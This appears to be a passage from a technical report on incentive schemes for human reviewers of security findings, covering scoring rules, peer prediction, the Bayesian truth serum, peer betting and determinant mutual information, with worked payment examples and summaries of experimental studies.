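All of this assumes that the organiser learns the truth about every finding, which it rarely does. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) notes that proper scoring rules keep their properties when verification is possible but not certain, because a fixed chance of being scored reduces all expected payments in the same proportion. An organiser who checks one verdict in ten can multiply the payments by ten to make up for this.

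The chance that a finding is checked must not depend on the reviewer's answer. With security findings it usually does, because wrong rejections rarely come to light. An organiser who waits for a patch or an attack before paying will only pay reviewers who said "valid".

Lenders have a similar problem, because they find out whether a borrower repays only if they make the loan. York and colleagues give an example with a quadratic rule that pays only when the reported chance of repayment is above 60% and the lender therefore lends. A neighbour who believes the chance is 30% earns nothing by saying so, but reporting slightly over 60% leads to a loan and an expected score of 0.40. A reviewer would have the same reason to accept doubtful findings if only accepted findings were followed up. Fines for mistakes found during follow-up instead encourage reviewers to reject everything.

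York and colleagues first consider a fixed payment for any report at or below the cutoff, equal to what an honest report at the cutoff would earn. This removes the reason to exaggerate. But all these reports earn the same amount, so a reviewer has no reason to distinguish a 5% chance from a 55% one.

A more general correction comes from research on decision markets, in which experts predict the results of several possible actions and a decision maker then picks one. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that only predictions about the chosen action can be scored, which gives experts a reason to steer the choice. The remedy, which *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) also uses, is to choose at random, giving every action some chance of being picked, and to adjust the score for the probability of picking the chosen action.

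To apply this method to findings, the organiser follows up every accepted finding and a random share of the rejected ones, say one in ten. It pays nothing for a rejection it does not follow up and ten times the usual score for one it does. If *φ* is the chance of a follow-up and *S* is the score, the reviewer's expected payment for a rejection is *φ* × (*S* / *φ*) = *S*, the same as if the organiser had checked every verdict. Random follow-up is easier to accept here than in lending, where the lender has to make some loans it expects to lose money on. The organiser only has to pay for a second look at some rejected findings.

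However, small probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose the organiser to large losses, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. If one rejection in ten is followed up, the prize in the 94% batch rises from $2,083 to $20,833. A careful reviewer of 100 findings rejects about five invalid ones but has a 58% chance of never winning the prize. In that case the reviewer makes about $1,250 after costs, while someone who accepted everything unread would have made $12,500. The two strategies pay the same on average, but few people would choose the careful one with that much risk.

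Two methods rely less on chance. York and colleagues collect reports from several people at the same time and base the decision on all of them. Someone who gives a low report may still be scored, because the others may be more optimistic, and under certain conditions this uncertainty makes honesty the best policy without any random choice. *Proxy Forecasting* suggests asking about something the organiser will observe regardless of its decision. For example, a reviewer could predict whether a supplied reproducer will crash a clean build that the organiser runs for every finding, although a correct prediction would not settle whether the finding is valid.

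### How people respond to scoring rules

The proof that the quadratic rule is proper assumes that people care only about their average pay. Cautious people may report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe, to avoid a very low payment. Economists therefore often use the *binarized scoring rule*, in which the report determines the chance of winning a fixed prize rather than the size of the payment. In theory, everyone who wants the prize should report honestly, however cautious they are.

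In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a randomly chosen urn was red and asked them to report it back for a chance to win $8. All participants heard that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning, and some also saw the exact odds of winning for each possible report. Those who saw the odds gave a false answer 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. When the true chance was not 50%, the figures were 52.8% and 20.3%, and most false reports from those who saw the odds lay between the true chance and 50%.

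The odds help to explain this. Someone who knows the chance of red is 80% and says so has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, because red is four times as likely as blue, but it can look like giving up five points to gain fifteen. A calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced false reports only to 32.5%. The ordinary quadratic rule did little better than the lottery version, with 39.2% false reports when people saw the payments and 25.6% when they did not.

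An organiser could keep the formula to itself and simply tell reviewers that honesty pays best, but *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) adds that this is honest only if the payment rule really makes it true. The formula may also not stay secret, because reviewers who are paid regularly could learn it from their payments. Danz and colleagues gave another group no odds at the start, but showed them after each round what chance of winning their answers had earned. The share of false reports in that group rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

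Later work mostly supports these results. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that the binarized rule took people more time and produced larger errors than asking them without paying for accuracy. A replication with new data would be more informative than a reanalysis, but Lehmann's *Replication* (2025) recruited only 8 of its planned 140 participants.

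Other evidence favours scoring rules. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives, and those paid by a proper scoring rule were more accurate than a control group. According to Lehmann's review, the study had 1,284 participants, and the researchers used examples to explain the general idea of the scoring rather than its exact workings. That fits with Danz and colleagues' finding that people do better when they don't see the formula.

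The forecasting study is closer to reviewing in one important way, because Danz and colleagues' main measure asked people to repeat a number they already had. That tested honest reporting, not willingness to work for an answer. Misreporting by ten points also cost people only about eight cents on average. With the $6,194 payment in the running example, it would cost $62, which a reviewer might take more seriously. Neither study involved code or security findings.

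Danz and colleagues suggest asking simpler questions with starker incentives, such as which outcome is most likely or whether a probability is above some cutoff. Asking for the most likely outcome amounts to using the fixed bonus, which fails at a 94% base rate. But setting the cutoff at the base rate gives the bet that is best under Li and colleagues' theory. After the signal "invalid" in the 94% batch, answering "invalid" is worth $760 on average and answering "valid" $84, so a reviewer can see which is better without a calculator. A reviewer who answers "invalid" still has a 64% chance of being paid nothing for the finding, and none of these experiments shows how many people would take that bet.

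## Paying a reviewer for agreeing with another reviewer

If the organiser cannot learn whether a finding is valid, it can still ask a second reviewer. In the simplest scheme, two reviewers judge the same finding separately, and the organiser pays each a bonus if their verdicts match. Each reviewer is called the other's *peer*.

Lehmann traces paying for agreement to a 2004 computer game in which pairs of strangers saw the same image and scored when they typed the same label. The game was a cheap way to label images, but matching discourages people from reporting anything their partner is unlikely to know. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx". A reviewer who notices a subtle reason why no attacker could reach the flawed code has the same incentive to withhold it, because the peer may well miss it and answer "valid".

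### Why matching fails when most findings are valid

In the running example, two careful reviewers give the same verdict 82% of the time, since they are both right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. When half the findings are valid, a reviewer who guesses matches a careful peer only 50% of the time. Checking the finding carefully therefore raises the chance of a bonus by 32 percentage points, so any bonus above $312.50 covers the $100 cost of checking. That is a quarter more than the $250 needed when the organiser knows the truth, because the peer is sometimes wrong.

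When 94% of findings are valid, a careful peer says "valid" 85% of the time. A reviewer who marks every finding "valid" without reading it therefore wins the bonus for agreeing more often than a careful, honest reviewer does.

Even a reviewer who had done the work and received the signal "invalid" would not want to report it honestly. After that signal, there is still a 63.5% chance that the finding is valid. The peer says "invalid" 10% of the time when the finding is valid and 90% of the time when it is invalid, so the overall chance that the peer says "invalid" is 0.635 × 0.1 + 0.365 × 0.9 = 0.39. Writing "valid" therefore wins the bonus 61% of the time and writing "invalid" wins it 39% of the time, however large the bonus is. As a result, the scheme suppresses "invalid" verdicts, which the organiser is paying reviewers to find.

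*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a buyer paid for agreeing with the next would not report the bad experience. The paper's solution, *peer prediction*, also bases a reviewer's pay on a comparison with a peer's report, but does not simply reward matching.

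### Scoring the forecast behind a verdict

A reviewer with the signal "invalid" expects the peer to say "invalid" with probability 0.39. For a reviewer with the signal "valid", that probability is only 0.11. Both think the peer will probably say "valid", but their forecasts differ, and the organiser can use the difference:

1. Before the review, the organiser works out which forecast of the peer's verdict goes with each possible signal.
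2. The reviewer submits a verdict and nothing else.
3. The organiser looks up the forecast that goes with that verdict and scores it against what the peer actually said, using a proper scoring rule.

Under the quadratic rule from the previous section, the payments are as follows, in units that the organiser can scale up.

| | Peer says "invalid" | Peer says "valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer says "invalid" (forecast 0.39) | 0.63 | 0.85 |
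| Reviewer says "valid" (forecast 0.11) | 0.20 | 0.99 |

A reviewer with the signal "invalid" believes the peer will say "invalid" with probability 0.39. If the reviewer says "invalid", the organiser scores that forecast, and the reviewer earns 0.762 on average. If the reviewer says "valid", the organiser scores a forecast of 0.11, which the reviewer thinks is wrong, and the reviewer earns 0.680 on average. After the signal "valid", the reviewer earns 0.906 by being honest and 0.824 by lying. The honest verdict earns more in both cases if the peer is also careful and honest, so careful, honest review can be an equilibrium even in the batch where plain matching fails.

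Miller and colleagues note that the organiser can scale the payments to make effort worthwhile. Looking changes the reviewer's verdict in only 14.8% of cases and gains 0.082 each time, or 0.012 on average, so the unit has to be about $8,250 to cover a $100 review. The organiser need not spend anything like that much. It can deduct an amount that depends only on the peer's verdict, which the reviewer can't influence, and leave the incentives unchanged. Deducting $1,650 when the peer says "invalid" and $6,979 when the peer says "valid" reduces the whole scheme to two bonuses:

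- $3,546 if both say "invalid"
- $1,174 if both say "valid"

Reviewers earn nothing for a mismatch, so peer prediction looks like matching with a larger bonus for the rarer match. A reviewer whose signal is "invalid" expects $1,390 from reporting "invalid" and $714 from reporting "valid". A careful reviewer earns an average of about $1,100 per finding.

### What the organiser has to know

The organiser needs the base rate and the reviewers' accuracy to set these bonuses. Miller and colleagues assume that the reviewers also know these figures and that everyone agrees on them. They also assume that reviewers' errors are conditionally independent and that reviewers care only about their average pay.

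If the organiser gets the base rate wrong, the bonuses can reward a false report. Suppose the organiser sets the bonuses for a batch with 94% valid findings, but reviewers correctly believe that 98% are valid. A reviewer who gets the signal "invalid" then expects the peer to agree with probability 0.22. Saying "invalid" is worth $795 and saying "valid" is worth $911, so the reviewer hides the false positive.

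Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that this is circular. If people gave those ratings honestly without the scheme, it wasn't needed, and if they didn't, the ratings are a poor guide. An organiser of security reviews can partly avoid this problem by having people it trusts check the sample used to estimate the base rate, but the reviewers would have to believe the estimate.

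Even with the right figures, peer prediction rewards reviewers for seeing what their peers see. Suppose a finding contains a convincing mistake that fools nine careful reviewers in ten. A reviewer who spots the mistake, and realises that most others won't, expects the peer to say "invalid" with probability 0.10. This is almost the same as the forecast used to score a report of "valid", so reporting "valid" pays best. The assumption of conditional independence rules out such cases, but they would often arise with real findings.

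### Why the uninformative equilibria survive

As with simple matching, every reviewer answering "valid" without checking the finding is an equilibrium. Each then collects $1,174 per finding, compared with about $1,000 for honest work after the cost of the review. If everyone answers "invalid", each collects $3,546, and the answers are useless to the organiser.

Changing the bonuses can't fix this as long as the organiser compares each reviewer with only one peer. *Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, explains that there is then always one answer that pays reviewers more than honesty if they all give it. With at least four reviewers per finding, the organiser can pay a reviewer the most for agreeing with the majority but not with everyone. That can make unanimity pay less than honesty, or stop it from being an equilibrium.

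*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) takes this further for questions with two possible answers. The method uses a carefully chosen scoring rule and all the other participants' reports to make honesty pay more than every other equilibrium, including those in which people answer partly at random. It works only if the organiser knows the probabilities and one answer is more common than the other. It therefore can't be used for the running example's 50% batch, because when "valid" and "invalid" are equally likely, reviewers who all report the opposite of what they found look just like honest ones.

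### Asking reviewers to predict one another

Another option is to learn the base rate from the reviewers instead of having to know it beforehand. In the *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each reviewer gives a verdict and predicts what share of the other reviewers will give each verdict. A verdict scores well if it is more common than reviewers predicted.

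For a verdict *v*, let *x* be the share of reviewers who gave it and *y* the geometric mean of the reviewers' predictions of *x*. A reviewer who gives *v* earns ln(*x* / *y*). Each reviewer also earns a prediction score, the sum over all verdicts of *x* × ln(*p* / *x*), where *p* is the share that the reviewer predicted for that verdict. This score is highest when the predicted shares match the actual shares.

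Suppose many careful reviewers judge one finding from the 94% batch. If the finding is invalid, about 90% of them say so, while the mean prediction for "invalid" is only 34%, so an "invalid" verdict earns ln(0.90 / 0.34) = 0.96. If the finding is valid, 10% say "invalid" against a mean prediction of 12%, and the verdict loses 0.19. A reviewer with the signal "invalid" can't tell which case applies, but expects to earn 0.23 by saying "invalid" and to lose 0.64 by saying "valid". An unpopular verdict can therefore be profitable, which simple matching prevents.

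The organiser no longer needs to know the base rate, but the reviewers still have to agree on it. The scheme also needs many reviewers, and its theoretical guarantee assumes an unlimited number. Lehmann gives the example of academic peer review, where a journal would need at least 16 reviews to test a prediction that one reviewer in 16 will recommend a paper. At $100 each, 16 reviews of a single security finding would cost $1,600.

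Small samples may also produce strange scores when there are several possible answers. Lehmann discusses a study in which experts forecast energy prices by choosing among ranges. In one case, the forecasts that oil prices would rise by 11–25% and by more than 51% both earned high scores, but forecasting a rise between those ranges earned a negative score. With severity ratings, the equivalent would be rewarding both "medium" and "critical" while penalising "high".

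Witkowski and Parkes devised a version that works with three reviewers, for questions with two answers. Each reviewer gives a verdict and a forecast of the chance that another reviewer will say "invalid". To pay the first reviewer, the organiser takes the second reviewer's forecast *f* and finds *d*, the smaller of *f* and 1 − *f*. The organiser changes the forecast to *f* + *d* if the first reviewer said "invalid", or to *f* − *d* if the first reviewer said "valid". The organiser then uses the quadratic rule to score both this adjusted forecast and the first reviewer's own forecast against the third reviewer's verdict.

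To see why this works, suppose the second reviewer got the signal "invalid" and forecasts 0.39. The adjusted forecast is 0.78 if the first reviewer says "invalid" and 0 if the first reviewer says "valid". If the first reviewer also got the signal "invalid", the true chance given both signals is 0.77, so the honest verdict, "invalid", gives a much better forecast. The honest verdict also gives the better forecast if the second reviewer's signal was "valid", so the first reviewer does not need to know the second reviewer's signal.

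*Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* removes the need for reviewers to agree on the base rate. The organiser asks each reviewer to forecast a peer's signal before the review and again afterwards. If the forecast probability of "invalid" rises, the organiser infers that the reviewer got the signal "invalid". The organiser infers the peer's signal in the same way and scores both of the reviewer's forecasts against it. The payment is *R*(*a*, *s*) + *R*(*b*, *s*), where *a* and *b* are the two forecasts, *s* is the peer's inferred signal and *R* is a proper scoring rule.

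In a second version, the reviewer gives one forecast beforehand and only a verdict afterwards. This is easier for the reviewer, but the organiser must know a lower bound on how much a signal changes people's forecasts. In the running example, that change is more than a quarter.

For security findings, the organiser could collect the first forecast after showing a short summary and the second after releasing the code and the reproducer. This works only if the organiser controls access, because a reviewer who has already seen the finding elsewhere can't give an honest first forecast. Both versions work only for questions with two answers, so they could cover "valid or invalid" but not a full severity scale.

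### What people did in a peer-prediction game

None of these schemes seems to have been tested on human review of security findings, so the evidence comes from games, surveys and forecasting. In 2014, Gao and colleagues published the first controlled test of peer prediction. They recruited nearly 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and told them a story about Halloween.

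A group of children visits one of two houses, chosen with equal probability. At one house, 20% of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears. At the other, 70% are M&M's. Each child secretly receives a sweet and then tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays according to a published table. The instructions emphasised that players could claim either sweet and that the clown could not check. Most groups played 20 rounds without talking, but they saw a summary of one another's earlier claims. Each player received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

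| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all claim the same sweet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, larger bonus for matching on M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% of games settled on "M&M's" and 5% or fewer on honesty |
| 3 players, equal bonuses | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% settled on "gummy bears" and under 4% on honesty |
| 4 players, unanimity not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty, and over half the players answered almost at random |
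| 4 players, unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty, and 26% of players were always claiming M&M's by the end |
| Fixed pay, playing alone | $0.90 | – | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

When the bonuses were equal, the payment table favoured neither sweet. But gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55%, and some players said afterwards that they had answered "gummy bear" because others were more likely to have received one. "Valid" would be a far more obvious choice in a batch where 94% of findings are valid.

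The results for the two four-player rules are the most discouraging. As theory predicted, hardly any groups settled on a unanimous answer, but players did not become honest instead. Removing the reward for a bad equilibrium may not be enough if players find the remaining rule hard to understand.

Kong and colleagues object that the task took no effort, since players only had to repeat what they had been given, and that nobody told the players about the honest equilibrium. A real organiser would encourage honesty. Lehmann adds that playing repeatedly with the same people made it easy to learn to coordinate, which an organiser could prevent by changing the pairings. Players on fixed pay were also alone and saw nobody else's answers, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of payment.

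The objection about effort matters most for security reviews, and it counts against both fixed pay and pay for agreement. Honesty was the easiest option under fixed pay in the game with sweets, but a reviewer on fixed pay saves $100 by not looking. Fixed pay would therefore probably work less well for security reviews than it did in the game. But reviewers who agree to always report "valid" also save the $100, so coordination is more tempting for them than it was for Gao and colleagues' players.

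### Telling people that honesty pays

Results for the truth serum look better, but most of the experiments did not test its payment formula. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding answers that nobody can check, calls the usual approach the *intimidation method*. Researchers tell participants that honest answers will earn them the most, but don't explain the scoring. Any effect may therefore come from the announcement rather than the formula.

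In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) asked people to flip coins and roll dice, and paid extra for reporting heads or high numbers. They could not tell which individuals lied, but they knew how often an honest group should report each result. Some participants read that an algorithm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would score how truthful and informative they were, and that the top third would earn another 50 cents. These participants exaggerated less than the others. Lehmann notes that showing people their scores after each report added little, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the announcement.

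Weaver and Prelec (2013), which Lehmann also reviews, asked participants whether they recognised various names, some of which the researchers had made up. Participants who were told that honesty paid claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up names, even when they earned a little for each name they claimed to know. In one experiment, the researchers didn't tell participants that honesty paid and only showed them their truth-serum scores as they went along. Their answers still became more accurate, which is some of the best evidence that the formula itself can work.

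The size of the effect varies. When Barrage and Lee (2010) had students vote on donating to a public good, 81% were in favour if the vote was hypothetical and 40% if it was real. Support in the hypothetical vote fell to 66% when students were told that honesty paid, so this removed less than half of the exaggeration. Another experiment found no effect on questions about people's own health, well-being and language knowledge.

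Most of these studies measure honesty about something the participant already knows, but a reviewer has to work to find the answer. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested something closer to review by paying non-expert raters to judge online content under a range of social and financial incentives. Lehmann reports that raters who received a description of the truth serum were more accurate than those paid by a proper scoring rule. Raters generally did better when a financial incentive made them think about how others would answer, so the instructions may have mattered more than the payment formula.

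A promise that honesty earns the most is harder to keep with a truth serum than with a proper scoring rule, because it is true only if the other reviewers are honest and the truth serum's assumptions hold. Lehmann warns that making the promise regardless could be deceptive, and that people may stop trusting the organiser if they find out.

### Betting on what other reviewers will say

*Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) uses a simple payment rule. Before anyone answers, the organiser announces the share of "yes" answers it expects. Someone who answers "yes" earns a fixed amount for each percentage point by which the actual share exceeds the expected share, and loses the same amount for each point by which it falls short. For someone who answers "no", the gains and losses are reversed. If everyone gives the same answer, the organiser cancels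 all the bets.

In the 94% batch, the organiser would announce that it expects 85.2% of verdicts to be "valid". A reviewer whose signal is "invalid" thinks that only 60.8% of the others will say "valid", so betting on "invalid" is attractive even though it will probably be the minority answer. Reviewers earn nothing if they all answer "valid" or if they answer at random in the expected proportions. Honest reviewing earns 0.072 of the fixed amount on average, so it pays better than either if a review costs $100 and the fixed amount is larger than $1,385.

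The proof assumes an unlimited number of reviewers for each question. With only two reviewers, every match would be unanimous and the organiser would cancel the bets. A reviewer who accepts an invalid finding that 90% of the others reject would also lose about $1,040. Reviewers who think the announced share is too low can bet on "valid" without reading anything.

Baillon and colleagues tested whether the bets made people work. They recruited 210 students through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, and showed them ten pairs of boxes of coloured balls. For each pair, the students had to say which box was the "actual" one. They could see a ball from that box first if they counted the zeros in a grid of digits. Students paid for correct answers were 23 percentage points more likely to do the counting than students paid a flat fee, and those who bet on their peers were 14 to 16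 points more likely.

So peer betting achieved about two-thirds of the effect of paying for correct answers, without using those answers. This experiment is more relevant to security review than the Halloween game because participants had to choose whether to work. But it was a much easier test than security review would be, since counting zeros takes moments and participants could not coordinate over repeated rounds. Those who skipped the counting tended to choose boxes in roughly the expected proportions. A reviewer who did the same would produce a believable share of "invalid" verdicts without opening a file.

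A second experiment asked students in Britain whether they had recently been in situations that Covid-19 guidance advised against, such as sharing a lift. The expected share was the previous week's result. For questions about whether something had happened at least once, betting raised the share who admitted it by around 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 or 9 in the second. Showing people the previous result without a bet had no effect. But nobody could check the answers, so the increase might include people who were simply betting that others would admit more. Lehmann reports that betting also lowered participants' ratings of how well they understood the survey, and that a very similar scheme made no difference to honesty in another study.

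### Comparing reviewers with a stronger group

A single peer may be careless or wrong, so the organiser can instead compare each reviewer with the combined opinion of a group, which is usually more accurate than any one member. Lehmann cites a 2025 experiment on unlikely events in which scoring forecasts against the group's combined opinion improved them as much as scoring them against the truth with the quadratic rule. The experiment is a useful comparison for a batch in which invalid findings are rare, although forecasting is a different task from checking code.

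The forecasting experiment by Karger and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, also tested this approach. One group earned more for correctly predicting what a separate team of proven forecasters would say. Its members were slightly less accurate than those scored against the truth, but the difference could have been due to chance. They spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources.

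The proven forecasters were paid for accuracy, and participants may have trusted them to be close to the truth. That could explain why this worked better than asking strangers on Mechanical Turk to match one another. An organiser could do something similar by having a few trusted experts judge some findings and paying other reviewers to predict the experts' verdicts. Reviewers would then have less to gain from agreeing among themselves to answer "valid", but they would still have little reason to report a problem they expected the experts to miss.

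Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too thin to recommend any of the schemes yet, and argues that they should be compared with just asking people and paying them a flat fee, which often works reasonably well. A large part of the problem is that the schemes are complex, and participants can't respond to an incentive if they don't understand how their answers affect their pay. The schemes with the strongest theoretical guarantees tend to be the hardest to explain.

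## Paying for correlation across many findings

When two reviewers both call a finding "valid", the organiser cannot tell whether they examined the code or write "valid" every time. The organiser can learn more by comparing their verdicts across a batch of findings. If the reviewers examine the code, their verdicts match more often when they are about the same finding than when they are about different findings, whereas if they always write "valid", their verdicts match equally often in both cases.

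Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, turned this difference into a payment. They were writing about tasks such as labelling images, spotting abusive content and grading coursework in large online classes, where accuracy depends on effort that the organiser cannot see. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, describe a simple version:

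1. Two reviewers judge the same finding, and the organiser gives the reviewer a point if the verdicts match.
2. The organiser picks another finding, which the peer judged and the reviewer did not. It takes a point away if the reviewer's verdict on the shared finding matches the peer's verdict on this other one.

Call the result, which can be 1, 0 or −1, the *difference score*. To find its average, let *p* be the base rate and *q* the accuracy of a careful reviewer. Two careful reviewers agree on a shared finding when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Each says "valid" with probability *m* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so their verdicts on two unrelated findings agree with probability *m*² + (1 − *m*)². Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves

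2*p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1)².

In the running example's 94% batch, careful reviewers agree on 82% of shared findings and 74.8% of unrelated ones, so their average score is 0.072. In the 50% batch, they agree on 82% and 50%, so their average score is 0.32. A reviewer who always answers "valid" or guesses at random averages zero in either batch.

A point must be worth $1,385 in the 94% batch and $312.50 in the 50% batch to cover a $100 review. Peer betting also needed $1,385 a point, because it compares agreement with the same benchmark, but it required the organiser to announce the expected share of "valid" verdicts. Here that share comes from the batch.

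The score also rewards unpopular verdicts. In the 94% batch, a reviewer whose signal is "invalid" expects the peer to reject the finding with probability 0.39, but the peer rejects only about 15% of findings overall. Saying "invalid" therefore earns 0.24 on average, and saying "valid" loses 0.24.

A careful reviewer's score still depends on the peer. If the peer is right only 70% of the time, the careful reviewer's average score in the 94% batch falls by half, to 0.036. If the peer doesn't examine the findings at all, it falls to zero, so it is still an equilibrium for nobody to examine them. Reviewers now earn nothing in that equilibrium, whereas under simple matching they earned more than they would have for honest work.

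### Answers with more than two levels

In 2016, Shnayder and co-authors extended the idea to questions with several possible answers, such as severity. Their scheme is called *correlated agreement*, and Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, set it out as follows:

1. For each pair of answers, the organiser works out how often two reviewers give that pair on the same finding. It subtracts how often the pair would occur if their answers were unrelated.
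2. If the result is positive, the pair counts as agreement, even if the two answers differ.
3. The organiser calculates a difference score using this broader definition of agreement, and averages it over every choice of shared finding and comparison finding.

Suppose two reviewers rate severity as in this invented table. The figures in brackets show how often each pair would occur by chance.

| | Peer says low | Peer says medium | Peer says high |
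|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer says low | 28% (16%) | 9% (14%) | 3% (10%) |
| Reviewer says medium | 9% (14%) | 16% (12%) | 10% (9%) |
| Reviewer says high | 3% (10%) | 10% (9%) | 12% (6%) |

"Medium" and "high" occur together slightly more often than by chance, so that pair counts as agreement. A reviewer who writes "high" whenever the honest answer is "medium" therefore earns as much as an honest one. Correlated agreement guarantees that reviewers can't earn more by answering falsely, and that they earn less if their answers are unrelated to the findings, but it may give them no reason to distinguish neighbouring levels of severity.

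The organiser also has to know which pairs of answers count as agreement, or estimate this from a large batch. This is easy if the only answers are "valid" and "invalid" and careful reviewers agree more often than chance. The scheme then reduces to the difference score.

### Payments that no distortion can raise

Kong and Schoenebeck proposed a more general approach in 2019, which Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) develop in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*. It starts from two requirements:

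- A reviewer cannot raise their expected pay by garbling their signal, which means altering it by a rule that uses no further information about the finding. Answering "valid" every time is a garbling, and so is rejecting one finding in ten at random.
- If the two reviewers' verdicts are unrelated, their expected pay is zero.

Shannon's *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, meets both requirements. If a reviewer's average pay equals the mutual information between their verdicts and a peer's, honest reporting is best whatever the peer does, as long as each reviewer applies the same rule to every finding. But no payment based on a fixed number of findings has exactly that average.

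Kong's *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) introduced a measure that avoids this problem, *determinant mutual information* or DMI. For valid-or-invalid verdicts, the organiser proceeds as follows:

1. Give two reviewers at least four findings in common and split these into two groups.
2. For each group, count the findings that both accepted (*a*), only the reviewer accepted (*b*), only the peer accepted (*c*) and both rejected (*d*).
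3. Calculate the determinant *ad* − *bc* for each group.
4. Multiply the two determinants and pay in proportion to the result.

The organiser uses two groups because random verdicts produce positive and negative determinants that cancel out on average. Squaring the determinant of a single group would reward every chance fluctuation.

In the 94% batch, two careful reviewers both accept 76.2% of findings and both reject 5.8%, and each accepts another 9% that the other rejects. The determinant of the 2×2 matrix of these shares is 0.762 × 0.058 − 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.036, exactly half the average difference score. DMI pays in proportion to the square of this determinant.

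The main differences between the two payments come from squaring. If a reviewer reverses every verdict, the determinant changes sign but its square stays the same, so the reviewer earns the same under DMI but loses money under the difference score. DMI therefore works even if the organiser doesn't know whether honest verdicts agree or disagree. This advantage is small in security review, because the organiser usually does know and reversing verdicts saves no work.

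Squaring also makes a small reward much smaller. The difference score is about 4.4 times as high in the 50% batch as in the 94% batch, while DMI is almost 20 times as high.

### How many findings the reviewers must share

In August 2026, Aznag and colleagues proved that no payment based on three or fewer shared findings can meet both requirements, except one that always averages zero. With four or five findings and two possible answers, DMI is the only payment that meets both, apart from rescaled versions of it. The difference score needs fewer findings because it relies on the assumption that honest verdicts tend to agree.

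Their preferred way of paying DMI averages over every way of splitting the findings, which makes pay less variable. For four findings, it reduces to a short table:

- The reviewer earns 8/3 points if both reviewers accept the same two findings and reject the other two. The reviewer earns the same if the two disagree on all four and each accepts two.
- The reviewer loses 4/3 points if each of the four possible combinations of verdicts occurs once.
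- Every other outcome pays nothing.

| | Base rate 94% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference score, average per finding | 0.072 | 0.32 |
| Value of a point that covers one $100 review | $1,385 | $313 |
| DMI, average for four findings | 0.021 | 0.41 |
| Value of a point that covers four $100 reviews | $19,187 | $977 |
| Chance that DMI pays or charges anything | 2.1% | 20.3% |

In the 94% batch, a group of four findings rarely includes two that both reviewers reject, so a reviewer would almost always earn nothing. In rare cases, the reviewer would win about $51,000 or be charged about $26,000, so no organiser could run the scheme on groups of four.

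With six or more findings, other payments become possible. Aznag and colleagues multiply DMI by a factor that grows as either reviewer's verdicts become more lopsided. In the running example, this doubles the average for the 94% batch to 0.042 and leaves the 50% batch unchanged, which narrows the gap between the batches but doesn't close it.

Severity ratings need more shared findings. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) proves that a question with *n* possible answers requires at least 2*n* shared tasks, so the five severity bands from "none" to "critical" require at least ten findings. DMI can also miss real agreement when there are more than two possible answers. In one of Kong's examples, two people's answers are clearly related, but DMI pays nothing because one answer carries the same information as an even mixture of the other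 two.

Both reviewers must also choose from the same number of options. If one chooses among five severity levels and the other only between "valid" and "invalid", the reviewer with five levels earns zero on average under every payment rule that meets the requirements with a fixed number of tasks.

Payments can avoid these limits if the number of findings varies. In one design by Aznag and colleagues, the sequence of findings ends when the reviewer repeats their first verdict. The reviewer gains a point if the peer's verdicts on the first and last findings match, and loses one if the peer's verdicts on the first two findings match. With two possible verdicts, the sequence lasts three findings on average. A faster version pays more the longer the sequence lasts, so a reviewer could earn more by avoiding the verdict that would end it.

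### Seeing the whole batch

The guarantee for DMI assumes that reviewers treat each finding separately. But reviewers can look through the whole batch first and may adjust their verdicts, for example to avoid rejecting everything. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) shows that such adjustments don't help a reviewer whose peers judge each finding by the same rule, so honest reporting is still one of the reviewer's best responses.

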